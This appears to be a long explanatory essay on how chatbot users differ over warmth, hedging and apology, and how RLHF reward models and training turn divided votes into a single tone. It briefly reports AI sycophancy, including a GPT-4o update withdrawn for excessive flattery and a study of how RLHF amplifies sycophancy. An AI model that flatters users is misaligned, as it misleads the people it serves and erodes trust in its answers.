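Other users had complained of the opposite fault. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic, and some people disliked the verbose, emoji-filled style of an experimental Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared this model with the public release, and their AI judge rated the Arena version more enthusiastic in nearly every pair of responses.

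### What complaints can show

These complaints show that some people care a great deal about warmth, but not how many, because people content with a chatbot's tone have little reason to post about it. Ten thousand upvotes would be 0.01% of a hundred million users, and some of those voters may have been objecting mainly to the sudden removal of a familiar product.

The release also changed more than tone. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) lists complaints that the new model was slower, gave shorter answers and had tighter usage limits. A user who found GPT-5 cold might have been content with the same tone in a longer answer. Someone who had confided in GPT-4o for months might have objected to any replacement out of attachment to the old model.

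Complaints in both directions are weaker evidence of opposed tastes than they appear. If all users preferred the same amount of warmth, somewhere between GPT-4o's and GPT-5's, they would find GPT-4o gushing and GPT-5 cold. Both complaints would appear, perhaps from the same people.

Opposite complaints about the same model are harder to explain this way. Altman's remark about differing opinions is useful here because it concerned the same two models at the same time, though users may have been weighing accuracy or speed as well as warmth. When ChatGPT gained new tone settings in December 2025, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* recommended them to readers who found the chatbot sycophantic. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* recommended them to readers who found it rude, and reported complaints about the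 tone of the recent GPT-5.2 model. These two journalists' accounts suggest that both views existed at once, but can't establish how common either was.

### Letting users choose a tone

In August 2025, Altman said the "real solution" was to let users customise ChatGPT's style much more. In November, OpenAI added base styles including Professional, Candid and Quirky, according to ARY News' *OpenAI adds warmth and emoji sliders to ChatGPT personalization* (2025). On 19 December, it added separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists.

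ChatGPT's controls for warmth and enthusiasm remained available in December 2026. According to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, updated around the start of that month, users can set each characteristic to More, Default or Less. More warmth means sounding sincere, kind and friendly, while more enthusiasm means showing excitement, curiosity and active interest. A user can therefore ask for more warmth without more enthusiasm. The page lists no separate control for humour or praise, although users can also choose a personality and write their own instructions.

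The settings could provide better evidence than complaints, because OpenAI can count how many people choose More and how many choose Less. Those counts would miss users who never open the menu, and OpenAI's page gives no figures. Offering both options suggests that the company expects demand for each, but one group could still be very small.

A change of setting would also be hard to interpret if it altered more than tone. OpenAI specifies that reducing warmth should not change an answer's length or completeness, which is close to the comparison needed to show that users value warmth in opposite directions. Its sample answers about preparing for a job interview don't quite meet this standard. The warmer answer begins "You've got this" and recommends a few strong stories, practising aloud and showing curiosity about the team. The less warm answer recommends researching the company, preparing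 questions about the role and confirming the logistics. A user who preferred the less warm answer might dislike encouragement, or might just want the more complete checklist.

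## Do people disagree over hedging and apology?

Users seem to be more divided over hedging than over a positive tone. On average, Arena users hardly care how firmly a chatbot words its claims, but this average appears to combine people who like cautious wording with people who dislike it. There is less evidence on apology, and it comes mainly from one experiment, in which sociable and less sociable participants tended to prefer different kinds of apology.

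### Finding a split in anonymous votes

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Andrey Fradkin, Yan Si and Georgios Zervas fitted a choice model to 115,396 Arena votes and tested its predictions on 12,921 more. In the model, each visitor can choose answer A, choose answer B, or reject both as bad. A tie counts as half a vote for each answer.

An answer's value to a user is a sum. It includes the answer's factual accuracy, which an AI judge scored from 0 to 10, thirteen features such as length, emojis and hedging, and a fixed amount for the model that wrote it. The user's coefficient on hedging has three parts:

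coefficient = average over users + adjustment for the prompt + this user's deviation.

As in the random-slopes model, the deviations follow a normal distribution. If v(A) and v(B) are the values of the two answers and v(0) is the value of rejecting both, the probability that the user chooses A is

P(A) = exp(v(A)) / (exp(v(A)) + exp(v(B)) + exp(v(0))).

Among visitors who don't reject both answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

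The model averages the probability of each vote over the ways a user's taste for hedging might deviate from the average, without using voters' identities. The fitted spread of these deviations is the one that best matches the votes. Suppose answer A is good enough in other respects to win 73.1% of the time, and the average user is indifferent to hedging. If only one of the two answers hedges, A's chances rise with some users and fall with others, and its overall share moves towards 50%. With a spread of 0.41, the share falls to 72.4%. Rejections also help estimate the spread, because users who dislike hedging are more likely to reject both answers when both hedge.

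A difference of 0.7 percentage points is hard to detect without very many votes. The method also needs strong assumptions, because Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous two-way choices can't distinguish a divided population from one that chooses at random. Fradkin and colleagues overcome this limit by using rejections and assuming particular shapes for the distribution of tastes and the randomness in each vote.

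### What "assertive hedging" means

An AI model labelled 18% of answers as containing tentative hedging and 47% as containing assertive hedging. The paper doesn't define assertive hedging, which sounds like a contradiction. The label might mean a qualification stated firmly, as in "This usually works", or it might mean confident wording, which is the opposite of hedging.

One clue favours confident wording, but it isn't decisive. The researchers wrote instructions for a chatbot to match the tastes of simulated users, and one set includes "Keep claims measured rather than categorical". That instruction would suit somebody who dislikes confident claims, but also somebody who likes tentative ones. The figures for tentative hedging are the safer guide to hedging in the ordinary sense.

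### Small averages and wide spreads

The table gives the researchers' estimates for both kinds of hedging and for positive tone. The other columns follow from the earlier formulas. The last column shows how often roughly the middle 95% of users would choose an answer with the feature over an otherwise equal answer without it.

| Feature | Mean | Spread | Users who like it | Users who dislike it | Chance of choosing the answer |
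|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive hedging | −0.05 | 0.41 | 45% | 55% | 30% to 68% |
| Tentative hedging | −0.10 | 0.30 | 37% | 63% | 33% to 62% |
| Positive tone | 0.04 | 0.05 | 79% | 21% | 49% to 53% |

A user with average tastes would choose an answer with assertive hedging 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if nobody cared about it. But the spread in preferences is eight times the size of the mean, so nearly as many users like this wording as dislike it. About 19% of users would choose such an answer less than 40% of the time, and 13% would choose it more than 60% of the time. The other two thirds have a mild preference or none.

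The size of the minority that disagrees with most users depends on the mean preference as much as on the spread. Preferences for tentative hedging and for an answer one standard deviation longer have the same spread, 0.30. But the mean for length is 0.39, so Fradkin and colleagues estimate that only 9% of users prefer shorter answers. The minority is much larger for tentative hedging because its mean is close to zero.

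If assertive hedging does mean confident wording, the average user slightly prefers answers that are neither emphatic nor tentative. The model treats a user's tastes for different features as unrelated, so it can't be used to test the natural expectation that people who like confident claims also dislike tentative ones.

### How reliable the spreads are

As with warmth, people with the same tastes can seem to disagree about hedging because they ask different questions. Everyone might welcome "probably" in an answer about a medical symptom and dislike it in one about the capital of France. The model adjusts for the prompt using three scores that an algorithm derived from the prompt's text, but a one-standard-deviation change in any score moves the hedging coefficients by at most 0.06. Either the request makes little difference to how people feel about hedging, or the scores don't capture the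 relevant differences between requests, in which case the spread overstates how much users disagree.

A user's taste may also change from one vote to the next. Arena links some votes to the same visitor, mostly within one sitting, but the researchers didn't use those links. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish lasting differences between people from changes in one person's taste.

The estimated spread is also less precise for tentative hedging than for assertive hedging. For assertive hedging, the standard error is 0.09, so the data are consistent with a true spread between roughly 0.2 and 0.6. For tentative hedging, the standard error is 0.14, and the true spread could be quite small. If it were 0.10, only 16% of users would like tentative wording, instead of 37%.

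To test the method, Fradkin and colleagues generated 100 artificial datasets of 80,000 votes from their fitted model and estimated the spreads again. The average estimates were close to the true values: 0.42 against 0.41 for assertive hedging, and 0.32 against 0.30 for tentative hedging. The estimate for tentative hedging was near zero in only 2% of the datasets. This suggests the sample is large enough, but it doesn't test the model's assumptions, since the artificial votes satisfied all of them.

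The same test estimated the spread for positive tone much less accurately. The true spread was 0.05, but the average estimate was 0.19, and 9% of the estimates were near zero. In the real data, the estimate is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.18, so Arena users may be more divided over positive tone than the estimate suggests. If the spread were 0.30, 45% of them would dislike it. The contrast with hedging is a reasonable reading of the estimates, but the data do not firmly establish it.

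### Uncertain answers in other datasets

Movva and colleagues found features related to certainty in six of the datasets they analysed, including PKU-SafeRLHF, in which raters compared answers to requests that were often harmful. The table shows how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held equal.

| Dataset | What the answer did | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
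| Arena | Used cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Expressed uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserted definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Made its advice depend on the person's circumstances | +1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Used tentative language instead of direct statements | +3 |
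| Reddit | Gave a definitive answer | +8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gave a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |

Several of the features combine hedging with a failure to answer, although most of these results look like a general dislike of hedging. For example, someone who asks why a car won't start might be told "It's hard to say without more information" or "It's probably the battery, so test that first". Both replies express uncertainty, but only the first doesn't answer the question. The features with the largest penalties resemble the first reply.

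The two features closest to the second reply had small positive effects. Advice that depended on circumstances gained one point in Community Alignment, and tentative language gained three in PKU-SafeRLHF, though the second gain could easily be due to chance. The Arena figures support the same explanation. Cautious framing loses 21 points in the analysis by Movva and colleagues, so it wins only about 40% of the time. In the choice model, which holds accuracy fixed and labels only the wording, an average user chooses the tentative answer 47.5% of the time. Voters seem to object mainly to getting no answer, and only slightly to words like "probably".

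PRISM participants voted against definitive opinions and also against uncertainty in place of an answer. Each participant may have wanted moderate certainty, or some may have disliked the opinions while others disliked the evasions. The two features may also occur in different conversations, since people dislike an answer that takes sides on abortion and an answer that avoids a factual question for different reasons. An average over all participants is consistent with all three explanations.

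Findeis and colleagues found that Arena voters favoured answers with more confident statements (0.10 on their measure of strength) and disfavoured those that acknowledged limitations or uncertainty (−0.05). Voters also favoured answers that the AI judge considered more factually correct (0.11). A chatbot has less reason to hedge when it is likely to be right, so some voters may have chosen confident answers because they were correct. If "assertive" means confident, this could explain why the choice model, which controls for accuracy, shows no average preference for assertive wording.

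### Readers' reactions to stated uncertainty

An experiment on science news comes closer to measuring opposed reactions in individual people. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), Ratcliff and Wicke (2023) measured how much each reader preferred to hear about uncertainty, then varied whether a news story disclosed any. Disclosure had no overall effect, but readers with a strong preference trusted the scientists more when the story disclosed uncertainty. Readers with a weak preference found the story less credible when an outside scientist raised the doubt.

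A near-zero average can conceal this pattern, but here the researchers could tell the two groups apart by their scores on the scale. The result falls slightly short of opposite valence as defined earlier, because one group's reaction concerned trust in the scientists, while the other's concerned the credibility of the story and depended on who raised the doubt. A doubt from an outside scientist is also a criticism, whereas a chatbot that hedges is qualifying its own claim.

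The wording of a hedge can matter too. The same paper describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which users got answers to search questions from a language model. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made users less confident in the model's answers and less willing to act on them, but the users' own answers became more accurate. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had no significant effect on users' confidence or willingness to act. A user might therefore vote against a hedge that helped them, because it made the answer feel less dependable. Kim and colleagues didn't measure individual tastes, so we can't tell from their experiment whether some users welcomed the hedges.

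When researchers ask people directly, the answers seem quite different from the votes. Participants interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) all agreed that it was important to know how confident a chatbot was. One said this would help decide "how much research I should put in myself". But they disagreed about what confidence meant. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer, and another suggested marking the less certain parts of an answer with a percentage.

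People may say they want to know about uncertainty because it seems the responsible thing to say. They may also want something ordinary hedging doesn't provide. A "low confidence" label comes with a complete answer, and it is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. When chatbots add "it may help to" to sound and unsound advice alike, the phrase doesn't help readers tell which advice to trust. So a person could want confidence labels and vote against hedged answers without contradicting themselves.

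### Apologies for mistakes

When a chatbot makes an error, the user may want it to accept blame, explain what happened or just correct the mistake. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three styles of apology in a preregistered experiment with 162 participants. The rote apology consisted only of "I'm sorry" before the correction. The explanatory one added how the error happened, and the empathic one began with "I'm so sorry" and described the effect on the user.

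Participants read three conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a restaurant booking. In another, it cited an article that didn't exist. In the third, Alice said she liked problem solving, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching, and she asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. For each conversation, participants compared every pair of apologies. The correction that followed was always the same, so the options differed only in the apology.

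The explanatory apology for the wrong booking time was "It looks like I didn't account for the time zone difference", and the empathic one was "I realize this mix-up might have caused some confusion and inconvenience". The researchers ranked the apologies with a Bradley–Terry model.

| Error | First | Second | Third | Reliable differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory | Empathic | Rote | All three |
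| Invented article | Explanatory | Empathic | Rote | None |
| Gender bias | Empathic | Explanatory | Rote | Empathic over each of the others |

The rote apology came last every time, but participants still chose it often. The percentages that Ashktorab and colleagues report for participants' reasons imply that it won about 41% of its comparisons, while the empathic apology won 49% and the explanatory one 60%. A developer who adopted the winning style for everyone would go against a large minority of choices.

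Participants also explained each choice in their own words. The next table gives the most common reasons and how often they cited each one when choosing or rejecting each style.

| Apology | Reasons for choosing it | Reasons for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Rote | Short and direct (61%), good enough for the situation (16%) | Failed to acknowledge the error (4%), insincere (3%) |
| Explanatory | Gave an explanation (51%), showed empathy (16%), acknowledged the mistake (16%) | Unnecessary information (19%), excuses or shifted blame (12%), less credible (7%) |
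| Empathic | Acknowledged the effect of the error (26%), sincere and warm (25%) | Unnecessary information (14%), insincere about the effect (4%), patronising (3%) |

Most participants praised the apology they had picked and said nothing about the other one, so the last column understates how many people disliked each style. Even so, participants disagreed about whether the emotion in the same empathic apology was a virtue or a fault. They called it sincere and warm in a quarter of the explanations for choosing it, and insincere, patronising, grovelling, exaggerated or uncannily human in up to 18% of the explanations for rejecting it.

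Other objections had less to do with tone. The most common complaint about both longer apologies was "unnecessary information", and people who made it may not object to empathy. In the conversation about careers, some participants thought the chatbot was excusing itself when it blamed stereotypes in its training data, and they might have liked a different explanation.

Participants also disagreed over whether there was much to apologise for. Of the responses about the biased career advice, 40% treated it as a minor error and 19% as a major one. One participant thought Alice was "overly sensitive", while another said they would be "pretty upset". A person who sees no offence will find an elaborate apology absurd, but might welcome the same apology for a mistake they considered serious.

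### Sociable and less sociable users

The experiment gives some evidence of lasting differences between people. Participants rated how much they enjoyed casual conversation and small talk with a chatbot on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who gave higher ratings chose the empathic apology more often (B = 0.141) and the rote one less often (B = −0.134). B is the change in the log odds of choosing an apology for each extra point on the scale.

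These effects are moderate. If a participant with the average rating of 3.9 chose the empathic apology 49% of the time, one at the bottom of the scale would choose it 39% of the time and one at the top 60%. If the average participant chose the rote apology 41% of the time, the figures would be 51% at the bottom and 32% at the top. So the least sociable users would be slightly more likely than not to pick the bare "I'm sorry", the style that came last overall.

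Participants who believed that chatbots had less capacity for thought, feeling and moral judgment were more likely to choose the empathic apology (B = −0.145). This complicates the idea that people who like empathic apologies see the chatbot as something like a person. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that kind words may matter more to people who see the chatbot as lacking human qualities.

Some of these associations could be due to chance. The researchers related eight characteristics to three styles of apology, which gives 24 coefficients. Even if none of the characteristics mattered, about one coefficient would fall below p = 0.05 on average. The results for sociability (p = 0.002 and 0.004) are harder to dismiss than the result for beliefs about chatbots (p = 0.024). But each participant contributed about six choices to each regression, and an ordinary logistic regression treats such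 choices as independent, which makes p-values too small.

The experiment also can't show whether anyone dislikes apologies as such, because all three options included one. A fourth option with only the correction would have tested that. Participants were also imagining Alice's reaction, and Alice thanked the chatbot whichever apology they picked. Someone whose own booking had gone wrong might have been less patient with a long apology, or might have needed a sincere one more.

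### Apologies in refusals

When a chatbot declines a request with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the apology softens the refusal but doesn't admit a mistake, because the chatbot is presenting the refusal as correct. A user could appreciate an apology for a wrong booking time and resent this one, because the chatbot is expressing regret about something it won't change.

Votes on refusals are poor evidence of how raters feel about apologies, because raters react so strongly to the refusal itself. On Arena, refusing had the largest effect of any feature that Movva and colleagues found, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. An apology that often opens a refusal will be associated with those losses even if nobody minds the apology. In HH-RLHF, the researchers found a feature that groups apologies with refusals and pleasantries in place of useful content. It lowered an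 answer's chance of winning by 3 points, but the effect of the apologies can't be separated from the rest.

Comparing two refusals avoids some of this problem. Zhang and colleagues examined such pairs when they studied disagreements in MultiPref. In their published example, a user asks why Latinos are privileged. One answer says that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression. The other apologises, then denies that Latinos are privileged. Raters could have disagreed over the apology, the bluntness of the denial or which answer was true.

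Apologies have also become much rarer in refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent the same 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified how each one declined. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the two companies' models did so in between 0% and 4%. Apologies were more common in two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba, appearing in 14% of refusals by the smaller Qwen3-8B and 61% by the larger Qwen3-32B.

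The researchers also looked for hedging that makes a refusal sound less definite, and found none in any model. 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, and many offered help with something else. OpenAI's refusals moved from apology towards moral judgment over this period, while Anthropic's were already strongly judgmental in the earliest model studied, Claude Opus 3. Li and colleagues leave open whether developers intended the decline in apologies or caused it while pursuing other aims. They didn't study users' reactions, so the decline isn't evidence that users disliked the apologies.

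The decline makes it harder to learn users' tastes from new votes. If both answers in a pair refuse without apologising, the rater's choice can't show what they think of apologies. To find out, developers would have to add apologies deliberately.

Even controlled experiments on refusals have usually changed several things at once. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants rated 3,840 answers that ranged from flat refusal to full compliance. Among the answers that withheld something, participants reacted best to those that gave general information without actionable details, which reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. These answers contained neither a phrase such as "I'm sorry, I cannot" nor an open refusal, so their popularity could be entirely due to the information. Each participant also saw each type of refusal only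 once, which is too little to estimate individual taste.

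## What one score learns when raters pull in opposite directions

A scalar reward model gives a hedged answer a single score, even though some users like hedging and others dislike it. The score depends more on how many raters take each side than on how strongly they feel, so a slight majority can outweigh a minority that cares far more. Training can then turn that slight majority's preference into the tone that nearly every user receives.

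### The score for a divisive tone

Take a tone that an answer either has or lacks, such as warmth, and two answers that are otherwise identical. A share p of raters gain a from the warmth, and each of them chooses the warm answer with probability σ(a). The rest lose b, and each of them chooses it with probability σ(−b). The warm answer's share of all votes is then

q = p·σ(a) + (1 − p)·σ(−b).

If developers train on every vote, the gap between the two scores is again the logarithm of the odds:

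learned gap = ln(q/(1 − q)).

Mean utility counts strength of feeling directly. Compared with the plain answer, the warm one changes it by

p·a − (1 − p)·b.

| Case | Like warmth | Gain a | Loss b | Votes for warm answer | Learned gap | Change in mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 2 | 2 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Plain majority | 60% | 2 | 2 | 57.6% | +0.31 | +0.4 |
| Strong minority | 60% | 1.5 | 3 | 51.0% | +0.04 | −0.3 |

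In the even split, the opposed votes cancel, and the gap is zero no matter how strongly the two sides feel, as long as they feel equally strongly. In the strong-minority case, the 40% who dislike warmth feel twice as strongly as the 60% who like it. Warmth lowers mean utility, but the warm answer still gets the higher score.

Stronger dislike of warmth among the minority changes the vote little, because a rater who loses 3 from warmth already votes against the warm answer 95% of the time and can't go above 100%. If that loss grew without limit, the warm answer's share of the votes would fall only from 51.0% to 49.1%. If the majority gained 2 from warmth instead of 1.5, the warm answer would keep at least 52.8% of the votes however much the minority disliked it.

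*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a similar example, in which 70% of users slightly prefer one option and the outcome is the same however strongly the other 30% dislike it. The paper also shows that when the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, standard training learns a coefficient proportional to a weighted average of the raters' own coefficients. Each rater's weight is the variance of their votes on a given pair, averaged over all pairs, so people who vote very consistently on each pair get little weight. For example, if the difference in warmth between paired answers has a standard deviation of 1, a rater with a coefficient of −3 gets about two thirds of the weight of a rater with a coefficient of 1.5.

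This argument relies on consistent voting being a sign of strong feeling, which it may not be. A rater could choose the plain answer every time because the difference is easy to see, yet hardly care which one they get. In that case, the minority in the example might care no more about tone than the majority does, and a small positive score for warmth could be right.

The score gets the wrong sign only if tastes are also asymmetric. Aouad and colleagues prove that if raters' values are distributed symmetrically around the mean, the majority on any pair prefers the answer with the higher mean utility. The earlier estimates for hedging and empathy assume a normal distribution, which is symmetric, so they can't produce the strong-minority result. Those coefficients are also small, and σ is almost a straight line over a small range, so the learned gap stays close to the mean. For tentative hedging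 on Arena, with a mean of −0.10 and a spread of 0.30, the formula gives a learned gap of −0.10. No study described so far has found a minority that dislikes some tone strongly enough to reverse the score, but a model that assumes a normal distribution could easily miss one.

### Information missing from the votes

In the warmth example, the hidden context is which camp a rater belongs to. Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context more broadly. They write an answer's value as u(a, z), where a is the answer and z is anything else that affects the rater's choice. Besides the rater's identity, z can include the instructions the rater was following, facts available to the rater but not to the reward model, and momentary lapses of judgment.

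Their main illustration has the same structure as the strong-minority case. A company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions, and most of its customers come from high-income families. These students would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students, so most votes go against answers that mention them. The chatbot learns not to mention the grants. Most students benefit slightly, but the low-income students lose advice they may need to afford college.

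Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of mean utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes. In the warmth example, 60% of raters gain 1.5 in utility from the warm answer and 40% lose 3, and the warm answer wins 51.0% of the votes. It would also win 51.0% if every rater gained 0.04. Warmth lowers mean utility in the first population and raises it in the second, but anonymous votes on the pair look the same in both. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related work that reaches the same conclusion about direct preference optimization, and recommends giving raters three options or collecting other richer feedback.

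### Why the scores follow Borda count

With two answers, the reward model gives the higher score to the one more raters prefer. With three or more, it ranks them by Borda count, which is each answer's average win rate against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for a reward model that can give any answer any score and is trained on every pair equally often.

The proof uses the fact that, at the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, an answer's predicted probabilities of beating each opponent add up to its actual total of wins. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted total, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score. The small penalty on large scores changes the totals slightly but not the order. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives the corresponding result for direct preference optimization, so skipping the reward model doesn't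 avoid Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this ranking agrees with mean utility if raters' departures from the mean are independent from one answer to the next and have the same distribution for every answer, with exceptions for some unusual distributions. Careless mistakes might meet these conditions, but opposed tastes in tone don't. Raters disagree more about the value of a very warm answer than a plain one, and a person who dislikes one warm answer will probably dislike the next.

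Borda count can rank answers differently from mean utility even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher mean utility in every pair. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with two equally large groups of raters and three answers.

| Answer | Value to one group | Value to the other group | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
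| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, B beats A with 50.2% of the votes and C with 52.0%, and it also has the highest mean utility. But A beats C by a wider margin, with 57.5%, so each additional comparison with C helps A more than B. If A and B appear equally often, B gets the highest score when C makes up 2% of the answers that raters compare, but A does when C makes up 4%. The raters' tastes are the same in both cases, and collecting more votes on the same mix of answers wouldn't change either result.

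The same paper found this sensitivity in real opinions. It estimated the preferences of three political groups from 5,101 people's answers to a Pew Research Center question about buying an electric car. A moderate change in how often each response option appeared in the comparisons changed which option had the highest Borda count.

A chatbot's tone could therefore depend partly on which other answers its developers included. If A is warm and B is plain, the number of comparisons with C can determine which ranks higher, whatever C's tone is. Adding near-copies of an answer can also affect the ranking. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a way to reweight the Bradley–Terry loss to make it robust to such copies.

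Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count amounts to replacing each rater's value for an answer with its percentile among that rater's values for all answers, then averaging the percentiles. This gives extreme values less weight, which harms low-income students in the Pell Grant example. But it also stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the outcome for everyone, and the researchers point out that catering to such people could be dangerous.

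Raters can still gain influence under Borda count by exaggerating their preferences. A rater with a coefficient of −0.5 for warmth would choose the warm answer 38% of the time if they chose honestly. By always choosing the plain answer, they could count as much against warmth as someone who strongly dislikes it.

### From a small lead to a nearly uniform tone

The score affects users only through training, where β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, determines how much a given gap in score changes the chatbot's answers. The next table shows how often the trained chatbot would give the warm answer if the reference model gave the warm and plain answers equally often.

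| Case | Learned gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plain majority | +0.31 | 58% | 65% | 96% |
| Strong minority | +0.04 | 51% | 52% | 59% |

At a β of 0.1, a 60/40 split among raters produces warm answers 96% of the time. In the strong-minority case, the chatbot becomes warmer even though warmth lowers mean utility. If developers could train on mean utility at the same β, only 5% of its answers would be warm.

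Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which training nearly eliminates a minority's preference. They show that even a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent it, because the bias comes from how the training objective uses the reference model. Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with other common measures of distance doesn't remove the bias.

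Their experiments suggest that a reference model rarely starts out evenly split between two answers. For each prompt, they generated two answers with either Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B and calculated how probable each was relative to the other. These relative probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were spread much more evenly. The researchers suspect that length is the reason, since longer texts usually have much lower probabilities. These figures compare particular texts, so they don't directly measure a bias toward a tone such as warmth, which a chatbot can express in many ways. Still, the reference model's bias can be much stronger than the raters' preferences.

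Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which encourages variety so that the chatbot gives each answer about as often as the reward model prefers it. At a β of 1, it reduced their measure of mismatch for Llama-2-7B from 2.23 to 1.57. But for tone, matching the votes isn't obviously a good aim. If 60% of users want warmth and 40% want plainness, a chatbot that is always warm satisfies 60% of them, while one that is warm at random 60% of the time satisfies only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). Amplification leaves the minority worse off, but it raises average satisfaction when both sides feel equally strongly. The harm is clearer when the votes favour the wrong side to begin with.

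### When the votes cancel

If the learned gap is zero, training has no direct effect on tone. The exact solution keeps the reference model's odds, so if that model gives warm answers 80% of the time, the chatbot does too. The reference model got this habit from its original training text and from the example answers developers had it imitate, not from the votes. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* lists equal rewards and a weak penalty among the common settings in which a chatbot's answers become concentrated.

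Features that tend to accompany warmth can also change the chatbot's tone. Suppose warm answers are usually longer, and the extra length adds 0.3 to their scores. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot starts out giving warm answers half the time, it will end up giving them 95% of the time, even though raters were evenly divided over warmth itself. If the sympathetic sentences instead tended to replace useful detail, and this lowered the scores of warm answers by 0.3, the chatbot would give them 5% of the time.

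Training can make a warm tone more common even when warm and plain answers have the same average score, if warmth works very well in some answers and badly in others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the exact condition under which training makes a behaviour more common. In the notation used here, the average of exp(r/β) must be higher for answers with the behaviour than for answers without it. The highest scores dominate this average. Suppose every plain answer scores 0, while half the warm answers score +1 and half score −1. Both tones average 0, but with β at 0.5, the share of warm answers rises from 50% to 79%, because training makes the high-scoring ones so much more common.

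### Reward models on divisive pairs

According to the formula, a reward model trained on all the votes should give probabilities closer to 50% for pairs that divide raters, provided it can identify those pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Bradley–Terry reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training one version on majority labels and another on every individual vote. They grouped the test pairs by how much raters agreed and recorded the probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher.

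| Raters' judgments of the test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most declared a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| They diverged | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| They diverged, with a strong preference for each answer | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

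Training on every vote made the models less decisive overall, as expected. But on MultiPref, the model was almost as decisive when raters diverged (66.3%) as when they agreed (66.9%), and it was most decisive on pairs where each answer had a strong supporter. On HelpSteer2, the model was only four points less decisive when raters diverged.

These groups are small. In MultiPref, raters agreed on 127 pairs and diverged on 178, and both answers had strong supporters in only 74, so differences of one or two points could be chance. A well-calibrated model should have shown a much larger difference, because it should give each answer a probability of about 50% when a panel splits two to two.

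The models scored the two answers closer together when raters called a tie, so the gap did vary with the kind of pair. One explanation is that raters tend to declare a tie when two answers are similar, and to split when the answers differ in an obvious way, such as length. If most raters prefer longer answers, the model will score a much longer answer far higher, even on a pair where several people found it too long. The opposing votes would reduce the average effect of length on the score but wouldn't identify which pairs divided raters.

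Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between scores predicts that raters will disagree. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model trained on majority labels reached 0.458 on MultiPref, and the one trained on all votes reached 0.438. Two larger reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, reached 0.494 and 0.400. The larger models therefore didn't help, and developers who want to find divisive answers need something more than a single score, such as a distributional reward model.

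AI judges gave similar results. The researchers asked a language model to compare the answers and allowed it to declare a tie. On MultiPref it picked a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which raters agreed and 73.8% of those on which they diverged. On HelpSteer2 it picked a winner somewhat less often when raters diverged (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%). When most raters had declared a tie, it picked a winner 42.6% of the time on MultiPref and 51.9% on HelpSteer2.

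The judge also consistently took one side in some disputes related to tone. Zhang and colleagues compared refusals that had a given feature with refusals that lacked it, using pairs that had divided raters. Refusals that criticised the user's request or values won 65% of the time and lost 25%. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77%, while those that clearly stated a complete inability to comply lost 71%. So developers who switch from a scalar reward model to an AI judge may just replace the raters' average taste with the judge's. But the reward models in these tests were built on a language model from 2024, and newer judges may behave differently.

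### How much mean utility training can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much users can lose from a score that points the wrong way. They define distortion as the highest mean utility that any permitted chatbot could achieve, divided by the mean utility of the chatbot that training produces. A distortion of 1 means that users get the highest possible mean utility, and a distortion of 2 means that they get half of it.

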